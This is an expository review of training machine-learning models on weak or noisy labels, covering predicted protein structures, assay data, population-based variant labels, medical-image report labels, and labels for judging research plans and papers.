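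Apple's largest SimpleFold model was trained on about nine million predicted structures and 160,000 measured ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*SimpleFold*, 2025) built it almost entirely from standard components and found it competitive with more specialised programs. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* reports that about 97% of the training structures for OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, are predictions.

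The blog post also describes two ways in which AlphaFold 3's developers limited the damage from wrong labels. They trained the model to predict structures using both measured and predicted structures, but trained it to estimate its own errors using only measured ones, since the true error of a predicted structure is unknown. The new design also tended to produce false compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, so the developers added labels from an older model, which shows these parts as loose ribbons. Labels from a less capable model can therefore be useful where its mistakes differ from those of the new model.

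### Do the students inherit the errors?

The clearest evidence of inherited error comes from protein design. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected proteins that had both a measured structure and a confident AlphaFold prediction. The two versions differed by only about 0.2 Å on average. The researchers then trained four programs to work out a protein's amino acids from the shape of its backbone, the reverse of structure prediction.

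Programs trained on measured structures recovered 34% to 44% of the amino acids in measured test structures. The same programs recovered only 17% to 28% when trained on predicted structures. PiFold, which did best when trained on measured structures, dropped the most, from 43.8% to 17.2%.

Tan and colleagues traced the problem to AlphaFold's angles and bond lengths, which vary less than those in measured structures. Some of the variation in the PDB may be experimental error, but a design program still has to handle it. A biologist who wants to know a protein's overall shape can ignore a bias this small, but it matters to a program that depends on fine geometry. So whether a weak label is good enough depends on what the student model will learn from it, and pLDDT measures accuracy only for the predictions' original purpose.

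To correct the bias, Tan and colleagues trained another network to repair measured backbones that they had damaged. Running AlphaFold's structures through this network before training made the design programs significantly more accurate. As in quantum chemistry, a limited set of accurate data helped correct a consistent bias in a larger set.

Filtering was less successful in a related task, generating new proteins together with their sequences. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) tested a subset of about 160,000 AlphaFold structures that had passed a check for "designability", which roughly means that a suitable sequence can be found for the shape. Training on this subset didn't improve the generator, perhaps partly because the subset was smaller. The generator did improve when new sequences were written for AlphaFold's diverse shapes and the structures were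 then predicted again, so that each sequence matched its structure.

Inherited errors are harder to detect in structure prediction itself. If AlphaFold 2 confidently mispredicts the structure of a protein family that nobody has measured, models trained on its predictions will learn the wrong structure, and no test will reveal the error. A stricter confidence threshold won't filter out these predictions, because their confidence scores are high.

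### Boltz-2: learning from inconsistent assays

Drug developers also need to know how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Free-energy perturbation simulations can estimate this fairly accurately but are too slow for large collections of molecules. Public databases contain millions of measured binding strengths, but these are weak labels because laboratories used different protocols and many of the measurements are noisy.

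In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) filtered the records in several ways and used them to train an open model that predicts both structure and binding.

- For measured strengths, they kept only assays on a single protein, dropped any that the databases marked as unreliable, and dropped assays with too few results or too little variation between them.
- For large yes-or-no screens, they required at least 100 compounds and a hit rate below 10%, since a screen in which many compounds appear to bind is probably faulty. They also checked whether an independent assay had measured a binding strength for the hits.
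- They removed types of molecule that are known to give false signals in many assays.
- They removed records for which the predicted structure of the protein and molecule together had low confidence. This discarded about half of the results from the large screens and about a sixth of the measured strengths.

The last filter uses one model's confidence to select labels for another, and it may remove unusual proteins along with bad data.

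Passaro and colleagues also added 1.2 million untested pairs of proteins and molecules, which they labeled as non-binding. They paired each protein with molecules known to bind a different protein, avoiding molecules that resembled known binders of the first protein or of proteins similar to it. Most molecules don't bind to most proteins, so most of these labels should be right.

The training method deals with differences between laboratories. It trains the model to predict each binding strength, but gives more weight to predicting the differences between molecules in the same assay. Suppose one laboratory's protocol makes every molecule appear to bind three times more weakly than it does. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts every result by the same amount, so the difference between any two molecules in that assay is still correct.

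On a standard set of four proteins, Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the measured binding strengths, approaching the accuracy of the best simulations in less than a thousandth of the computing time. When Boltz-2 ranked molecules from a set of screening assays, the top 0.5% contained 18.4 times as many true binders as a random selection would. These results depend on the structural model and training method as well as the filtering.

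Results were much less consistent on eight private assays from the drug company Recursion. The correlation exceeded 0.55 on only three, and Passaro and colleagues call performance on the other five limited. They present this as a reminder that success on public benchmarks doesn't always carry over to real drug discovery.

In a later test on 57 pairs of drugs and kinases (a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target), the correlation was 0.82. But *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns* notes that many of the measurements had been public for years in the same databases that supplied Boltz-2's training data, so the study couldn't rule out that the model had been trained on some of them. The private assays are therefore a better guide to how Boltz-2 will do on a new drug project.

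### Population frequency as a label

A missense variant is a change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Many are harmless, but some cause serious disease. Tens of millions of missense variants are possible. Specialists record their judgements in a public database called ClinVar, which has classifications for just over 80,000 of them, according to *AlphaMissenseR*.

Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*, adapted AlphaFold to predict which missense variants are harmful without training on specialists' classifications. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* explains that the labels instead treat variants common in humans or closely related primates as harmless, and variants nobody has seen as harmful.

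The first label is used because natural selection tends to remove harmful variants before they become common. Variants that cause disease only in old age are one exception, but most of these labels should be right.

The second label must often be wrong. Many harmless variants are missing from the databases because they are rare and researchers have sequenced only a small share of the world's people. AlphaMissense itself classified 57% of all possible missense variants as likely harmless and 32% as likely harmful. Only a small fraction of the possible variants have been found in people, so most of that 57% must be variants nobody has seen, the same group that supplied the "harmful" labels.

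A made-up example shows why training can still work. Suppose 1,000 common variants are all harmless, and 400 of 1,000 unseen variants are harmful. Suppose also that half of all harmful variants change the protein's tightly packed core, but only 5% of harmless ones do.

| Location of the change | Common, harmless | Unseen, harmful | Unseen, harmless | Share with a "harmful" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
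| Core | 50 | 200 | 30 | 82% |
| Surface | 950 | 200 | 570 | 45% |

Although 60% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, a model trained on them will correctly learn that changes to the protein's core are more dangerous. The mislabeled variants are harmless and are split between core and surface in the same proportions as the common variants, so they shrink the difference between the "harmful" and common groups without reversing it.

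The percentages differ from the true risks, though. Among the unseen variants, 87% of changes to the core and 26% of changes to the surface are harmful, but even a type of change that never caused disease would be labelled "harmful" 37.5% of the time. The model can therefore learn to rank the changes correctly by risk from population data alone, but deciding which scores should count as harmful still requires reliable labels. For AlphaMissense, these came from ClinVar, where specialists consider 90% of the variants that the published cut-off marks as likely harmful to be harmful.

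The argument fails if unseen harmless variants differ from common ones in some way the model can detect. For example, some DNA changes arise much less often than others, and a model could learn to score them as harmful just because they are rare. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing unseen variants that arise about as often as the common ones.

### How AlphaMissense did in later tests

Google DeepMind (2023) reports that AlphaMissense outperformed other computational methods at classifying ClinVar's variants and at predicting the results of laboratory experiments. The ClinVar result is more convincing because the model hadn't trained on ClinVar. Specialists have studied some genes much more than others, and a model trained on their classifications could score well on other classifications of theirs by learning which genes usually have harmful variants. Population labels also contain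 many errors, but those errors have little to do with specialists' choices.

Another check comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, compared AlphaMissense and 38 other predictors with such measurements. AlphaMissense matched the measurements better than the earlier programs did.

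Averages can hide failures in particular genes. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports a test of 37 variants of IRF6, a gene linked to cleft lip and palate. Researchers put each variant into zebrafish that lacked a working copy of the gene and counted it as harmless if it restored normal development. AlphaMissense marked all 19 harmful variants as harmful, but also 15 of the 18 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 59%, compared with 51% for calling every variant harmful. The sample is small, and a variant that works in a zebrafish might still be harmful in a person, but a false-positive rate of 83% is too high for doctors to rely on these predictions.

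The review *Making sense of missense* discusses a different problem, in the gene CPA1. Variants that give the CPA1 protein a new, damaging effect can lead to pancreatitis, while variants that only stop it from working are usually harmless. AlphaMissense often marked the variants that stop the protein from working as harmful. In most genes that matter for health, a broken protein is harmful, and the model probably applied this pattern to CPA1, where it doesn't hold.

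Specialists' labels may sometimes be wrong. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* compared AlphaMissense with ClinVar in several groups of proteins. The correlation, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was above 0.6 in all but two groups. The paper suggests that one low score is due to too little data, and that the other, for the cystic fibrosis gene CFTR, may be due to poor ClinVar entries. Without experiments on the disputed variants, it is hard to tell whether the model or the database is wrong.

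Precision also depends on how common harmful variants are among those tested. Suppose half of the variants in a test set are harmful and the cut-off gives 90% precision. If a clinic applies the same cut-off to patients' variants, of which only 10% are harmful, precision falls to 50%, even if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless variants equally well.

Using a single cut-off for all genes adds to the difficulty, because the same score can mean different things in different genes. popEVE, a 2025 model from Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, is designed to correct this by using human population data to put scores from models of protein evolution on a common scale across genes. This should help with genes such as CPA1, where people tolerate a broken protein, but it may not identify the few variants that cause disease by giving the protein a new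 effect.

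## Medical images: labels taken from reports and diagnoses

Medicine has the longest record of using routine reports and diagnoses in place of annotations made for the purpose. Specialists have also checked many of these labels against the images, so the errors are unusually well documented.

### Tissue slides and multiple-instance learning

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A scan of one slide has billions of pixels, and the tumour may take up less than 1% of the tissue. Developers used to ask pathologists to outline each tumour by hand, which is so slow that one of the largest outlined datasets had only 400 slides. In *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) used the recorded diagnoses as labels instead. The team, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer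 Center in New York, used 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, covering prostate cancer, a common skin cancer, and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

A diagnosis shows whether a slide contains cancer, but not where. If every tile (a small square of the slide) in a cancerous slide were labeled "cancer", more than 99% of those labels could be wrong. Multiple-instance learning assumes only that a cancerous slide has at least one cancerous tile and that a cancer-free slide has none.

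1. Cut each slide into tiles and discard the empty background.
2. Use the current network to estimate the probability that each tile contains cancer.
3. Take the highest-scoring tile from each slide and give it the slide's label.
4. Train the network on these tiles only.
5. Score all the tiles again with the updated network, and repeat.

Every tile on a healthy slide is correctly labelled, so a high score there is always a mistake that training can correct. On a cancerous slide, the highest-scoring tile may at first show healthy tissue wrongly labelled as cancer. But similar tissue will also score highest on healthy slides, and training on those lowers its score. Over many rounds, only patterns found exclusively on cancerous slides keep a high score. These needn't be tumours. A pen mark that pathologists made only on cancerous slides would also keep a high score, though Campanella and colleagues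 removed fewer than ten slides for heavy pen marks.

The simplest way to use the trained network is to call a slide positive if the network flags any tile, but this makes false alarms likely. If the network has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each healthy tile, 39% of healthy slides with 5,000 tiles will have at least one false alarm. Campanella and colleagues therefore trained a second network to judge the most suspicious tiles together.

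The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive slide scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.991 for prostate cancer, 0.988 for skin cancer and 0.965 for lymph nodes. The second network significantly improved only the prostate result.

### Outlined tumours against recorded diagnoses

For comparison, Campanella and colleagues trained a model on the outlined tumours in CAMELYON16, a public contest dataset of lymph-node slides. They tested this model and their own on slides from the contest and the hospital.

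| Training labels | Training slides | AUC on 129 contest slides | AUC on 1,473 hospital slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined tumours | 270 | 0.930 | 0.727 |
| Recorded diagnoses | about 6,900 | 0.899 | 0.965 |

The model trained on outlines would have won the original contest, but its score fell 20 points on ordinary hospital slides, which included blurred scans, hurried preparations made during surgery, and tissue altered by chemotherapy. The model trained on diagnoses dropped about seven points when it was tested on the contest slides.

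The experiment doesn't separate the effect of label type from the effects of the number and variety of slides, and each model did better on slides from its own source. It does show that precise labels on 270 slides didn't make up for the lack of variety. Campanella and colleagues estimate that training with weak labels generally takes at least 10,000 slides to reach good performance.

The diagnoses were also more reliable than the term "weak supervision" suggests, because pathologists had made them for patient care, with extra stains and second opinions for difficult cases. The uncertainty was mostly about which tile contained the cancer. For the skin slides, a specialist read the written diagnoses and entered the labels by hand.

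When specialists re-examined the model's apparent errors, they found 37 slides that didn't match the recorded diagnosis, sometimes because the hospital had scanned a different slice of the tissue. Correcting these labels raised the lymph-node AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. But the specialists re-read only the apparent errors, so the corrections could only raise the model's score, and any slide on which the model and the record were both wrong still counted as correct.

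Accuracy also fell by three points when the researchers used another company's scanner, and by about six on prostate slides that other hospitals had sent for a second opinion. Most of the larger drop came from extra false alarms.

Paige, the hospital's commercial partner, was already developing products. According to 1stOncology's *Paige Announces World's First Clinical-Grade Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, the US Food and Drug Administration had granted Paige Breakthrough Device status for a different use from the one in the study. That status speeds up review but doesn't permit sales. In 2021, the agency authorised Paige Prostate, which marks suspicious areas on biopsy slides for a pathologist to examine.

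Later methods tried to reduce the number of slides needed. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*, used a pretrained network to represent each tile, then trained a much smaller one to weight the tiles. *Deep learning to assess microsatellite instability directly from histopathological whole slide images* points out another weakness of the 2019 method, whose first stage can select tiles with little or no tumour.

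By 2026, slide classification was almost universally weakly supervised, according to *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer*. Developers now also use labels that no pathologist could have drawn. A 2026 review, *Spatially resolved tissue architecture and computational pathology in pancreatic cancer*, describes models that predict survival, mutations and patterns of gene activity from ordinary slides. These labels are measured for the whole patient or tumour, and nobody knows in advance which part of the slide is informative.

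### Turning X-ray reports into labels

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray is free text, so a developer first has to convert it into labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) did this for 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital. Its program searched each report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for 14 findings, then applied grammatical rules to each mention. "No evidence of pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) gave a negative label, and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" an uncertain one. If the radiologist hadn't mentioned a finding, it counted as absent.

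The best way to handle the uncertain labels depended on the finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, counting them as positive gave the worst result of the five methods tried. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and a specialist panel usually decided that such images showed atelectasis. Irvin and colleagues could choose a rule for each finding only because three radiologists had labelled 200 sets of images directly. With so few sets, the difference for consolidation wasn't statistically significant.

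They tested the final model on another 500 sets, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer. The model did better than three other radiologists on three findings, better than two of them on consolidation, and worse than all three on atelectasis. On every finding except atelectasis, it was also at least as accurate as the labels from the text rules, even when every uncertain label counted as right. The model had become more accurate than its training labels, as in weak-to-strong generalization.

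Text rules produced the test labels as well as the training labels in ChestX-ray14, an earlier dataset of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, re-read 50 images for each label. The table shows how often he agreed that the finding was present, first by a lenient standard and then by one closer to clinical practice. The last column gives the accuracy the dataset's makers reported for their text rules on a different collection.

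| Label | Lenient reading | Clinical reading | Reported for the text rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not reported |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

These are one radiologist's opinions on small samples, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. The emphysema error is the easiest to explain. The word usually means a lung disease, but the text rules consistently applied the same label to subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin and appeared in 86% of the labelled images.

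### What radiologists leave out

Other errors would remain even if a program understood every report perfectly. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared a radiologist's labels for the 500 CheXpert test reports with the panel's labels for the images. The average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels.

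The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 cases, and the report labels missed 101 of them. In intensive care, where patients have frequent X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. Conversely, in 65 cases the report label was positive for fluid around the lung but the panel saw none. The reporting radiologists had earlier images, so they could describe a small remaining amount that wasn't clear from one image.

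These errors are systematic, so some of them can be predicted. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict an image's findings from its report, using a vision model's predictions as training labels. The language model's labels matched the panel's better than the CheXpert rules did, with an F1 score 0.14 higher, and better than those of the radiologist who had read the reports. This resembles quantum chemistry, where a consistent bias was easier to correct than scattered errors.

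Omissions also affect labels that radiologists enter themselves. In MURA, a set of arm and shoulder X-rays, radiologists marked each case as normal or abnormal during routine work. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, which is common and seldom urgent.

### Language models as readers

Language models extract labels from reports more accurately than the text rules do, but the labels are still limited to what the radiologist wrote. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, measured both the improvement and the limit. They used a 70-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run on its own computers, without sending patients' reports elsewhere.

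| Test | CheXpert rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against hand labels for the same reports | 0.860 | 0.936 |
| F1 against radiologists' readings of the images | 0.708 | 0.740 |
| AUC of an image classifier trained on the labels | 0.899 | 0.923 |

The labels summarized the reports much better but described the images only slightly better. Part of the remaining gap comes from disagreement between radiologists. On a small set of images with five readers each, the language model's labels agreed with the majority opinion of three radiologists at least as well as another radiologist did.

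The improved classifier also learned from details such as the location of each finding. Without these details, its AUC was 0.915, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the better labels. Leaving out findings that a radiologist had described only as "stable" also helped a little, because the word doesn't indicate whether the finding was present.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also compared their model's AUC for pneumothorax, 0.940, with the 0.943 of another team's model, which was trained on radiologists' own readings. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that expert labels would have helped little with pneumothorax.

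More recent language models can find mistakes in existing labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's reading of 24,434 chest CT reports with the labels in a public dataset. The two agreed on 96.4% of about 440,000 labels, leaving about 16,000 disagreements. A radiologist sided with GPT-5.4 on 72 of 97 sampled disagreements, and on 91 of 99 in a separate sample about enlarged lymph nodes. This procedure corrects labels that don't match the report, but it can't detect a finding that the report omits.

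Agreement between language models can't reveal omissions either. In *Med-AR* (2026), seven models labelled the same reports with an average kappa of about 0.83, roughly twice the agreement that Jain and colleagues found between reports and images. *Med-AR* warns that the models may share errors and treats their labels as weak supervision.

Few studies measure how much the remaining label errors harm the models trained on them. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that GPT-4o extracted labels from arm X-ray reports with an accuracy of 98.1% to 99.0%, but got every label right in only 74% to 86% of reports. The researchers trained useful classifiers on these labels, but acknowledge that they did not compare them with classifiers trained on human labels.

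### A small panel-checked set in eye disease

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2017) trained a model to grade diabetic damage to the blood vessels of the retina, which doctors score on a five-point scale from photographs. They trained it on 1.67 million photographs, most of them with a single routine grade from a screening programme. For 3,737 more, or 0.22% as many, three retina specialists graded each photograph separately and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The team used these photographs to choose the model's design and settings, not to train it, and tested it on another 1,958 that a panel had graded in the same way.

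When the specialists discussed the photographs, they found disease that their majority vote had missed. On the test photographs, each specialist alone detected 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote detected 88%, and they found the other 12% only through discussion. Many graders overlooked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm and appears in the same place in many photographs, so it can mislead several graders at once.

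The next table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease when the researchers scored the same models against the two standards.

| Model | Specialists' majority vote | Panel consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The earlier model was worse when judged by the panel's standard, and the total improvement was larger. The difference was greater for mild disease, where a single microaneurysm can decide the grade. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the panel's standard, but by less than one point when measured against the majority vote. A developer with only the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

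Krause and colleagues credit the small set with improving the model, but they didn't repeat the search for settings with routine grades. The new model also had more training data and a different design, so the panel can't account for the whole gain from 0.942 to 0.986. The panel demonstrably added a measurement accurate enough to show which changes worked. The final model performed about as well as individual eye specialists.

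### Shortcuts that went unnoticed

Weak labels worked well for training in both CheXpert and the eye study because the developers had kept better labels for tuning and testing. In pathology, Campanella and colleagues used recorded diagnoses for tuning and testing as well as training, but specialists had made those diagnoses by examining the tissue to answer the same question the model was given. ChestX-ray14 had neither safeguard, so a model could score well on it by reproducing the faults in its labels.

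A model could also score well by recognising the treatment. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed. A model that only looked for drains would find most of the labelled cases but none of the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but isn't a reason for it.

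Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a reproduction of a well-known model trained on this dataset. Its overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published result, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. This gap came to light only when a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that the missed cases seldom had drains.

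More accurate pneumothorax labels alone wouldn't have exposed the shortcut, because a test set with perfect labels could still consist mostly of patients with drains. Somebody also had to label the drains. Grouping the images automatically can help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal representation, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many. The same technique didn't separate the problem cases in MURA, where the model's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease.

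A shortcut can also be mistaken for a different problem. Earlier studies had found pneumothorax models to be more accurate for one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that men and women in the datasets had chest drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. Collecting more images of the disadvantaged sex might therefore not have addressed the cause.

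Hospital records don't list every feature that a model might use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that comparing patient groups can't reveal failures caused by subtle differences in how a machine took the image, because nobody recorded those differences. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer models that combine vision and language also failed on particular findings, which the overall score concealed. Labels from reports were too doubtful to settle the matter, so the researchers repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax by hand.

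## Judging research plans and papers

If two radiologists disagree about a label, a third can examine the image, but a research plan gives reviewers much less to examine. Carrying out the plan may take months, and experienced researchers often disagree about the same plan. Developers have therefore looked for labels in published papers, using either their content or their citation counts.

### Marking criteria taken from papers

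A published paper describes a problem, the constraints on solving it, and what its authors learned. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) turns thousands of papers into training data for a model that writes research plans, without expert labels.

1. A language model reads a paper and drafts up to three samples. Each has a research goal, 15 marking criteria and a reference solution.
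2. Another language model cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best sample from each paper.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan, with the criteria and the reference solution in front of it. For each criterion, it lists any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or needless cost. The plan meets the criterion only if the list is empty.
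5. The reward is the share of criteria met, so seven out of ten earns 0.7.

A model can usefully grade its own plans here because it grades them with a list of criteria that it didn't have when writing them. Checking whether a plan deals with a listed problem is easier than thinking of the problem. For example, one goal was to build a system that automatically improves the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of the criteria repeated requirements stated in the goal, but others covered things the goal left out, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

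At the end of the project, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, which took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its plans averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan.

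The trained model did less well on practical matters. Experts preferred its plans 77% of the time for meeting the goal's requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The problem came from the grader, which scored the plans as more and more efficient as training went on, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them as less so. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and the plans filled up with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version of the model from step 100.

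The criteria are biased toward one paper's solution because they are drawn from it. In the documentation example, one criterion requires a trial-and-error method, so a plan that solved the problem differently would fail that criterion. The criteria still helped considerably. In an experiment with a smaller model, training raised the share of criteria met from 12% to 30%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Training with grades based only on the general faults raised it to 21%, about half the gain.

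Nobody carried out the plans, so the 70% measures how they look to an expert reader. The evidence is weaker for medicine and the other sciences, because only a jury of three language models graded those plans. When such a jury compared machine-learning plans, it agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement.

### Citations as labels

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the research community's citations as labels. From 2.1 million preprints, they made 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same date, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

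In testing, each model judged every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Training raised Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Because it started far below 25%, a good part of its gain must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders. On papers published after the training period, the trained Qwen3-30B scored 83.1%.

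Citations depend on more than a paper's quality. Researchers also cite papers because the methods are reusable, the topic is in fashion or the authors are familiar. *TastyBench*, which ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, acknowledges that this measure favours improvements to algorithms and efficiency that many other projects can build on. A careful negative result is useful too, but gives later researchers less to build on. Tong and colleagues add that some influential papers get few citations at first.

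The researchers tested whether their judge was relying only on fame or subject. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and the other used 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so neither fame nor subject fully explains the judge's success. Without further training, the judge also predicted which paper got higher scores from peer reviewers (88.5%) and which got more attention online (86.3%). It's unclear whether it was judging quality or the appeal of the abstracts, since either would produce this pattern. Abstracts also usually report results, which research plans don't have.

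Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model writes several follow-ups to the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71. By majority vote, three other language models rated the trained model's ideas above those of the original model 81.5% of the time.

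However, the win rate was already 73% when the rewards came from a judge that hadn't been trained on citations. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the citations. The evaluation also relied mainly on language models, and nobody tested the ideas experimentally.

### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

A more direct approach is to ask experts, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how noisy their answers can be. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 research questions. For each proposal, four researchers gave scores independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

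Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what tossing a coin would give. Discussion raised agreement only when researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Agreement reached about 80% when a strongly confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

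The benchmark has 92 such pairs, on which estimated human accuracy is 77%. That figure applies to the clear cases, since the selection removed most pairs on which experts disagree.

Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In another 23%, the researchers disagreed on factual predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More raters would show which view is more common, but not which is right.

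Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Ninety-two pairs are too few to distinguish these models from each other. A model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and if all 19 had guessed, at least one would have had about an even chance of reaching 60%. The interval for Fable 5 runs from roughly 50% to 70%, and the interval for the human estimate runs from 68% to 86%. The evidence that Fable 5 is worse than the experts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than chance. The true intervals are wider because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

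Fable 5 doesn't seem to have been simply guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did, and hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Some of the failure therefore comes from judging proposals by the wrong criterion rather than from poor judgement of research.

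The labels may also be hasty. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argues that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

Models look much stronger when experimental results decide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research. Each model designed a series of experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

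TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth solving. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well models choose questions and design studies in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Finding errors in finished papers

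Many of the specific claims a finished paper makes about its data, methods and results are either true or false. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had reason to automate the checking because they couldn't afford to have people review all 1,000 economics papers that their University of Zurich project had generated with AI. The papers were on the effects of government policies.

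They wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). They planted known errors in papers and measured recall, the share that an automated verifier reported. In the main test, each paper had one planted error. The first reasoning models, from eighteen months before the study, had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models reported five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The price of the cheapest verifier with 50% recall fell about ninetyfold in a year.

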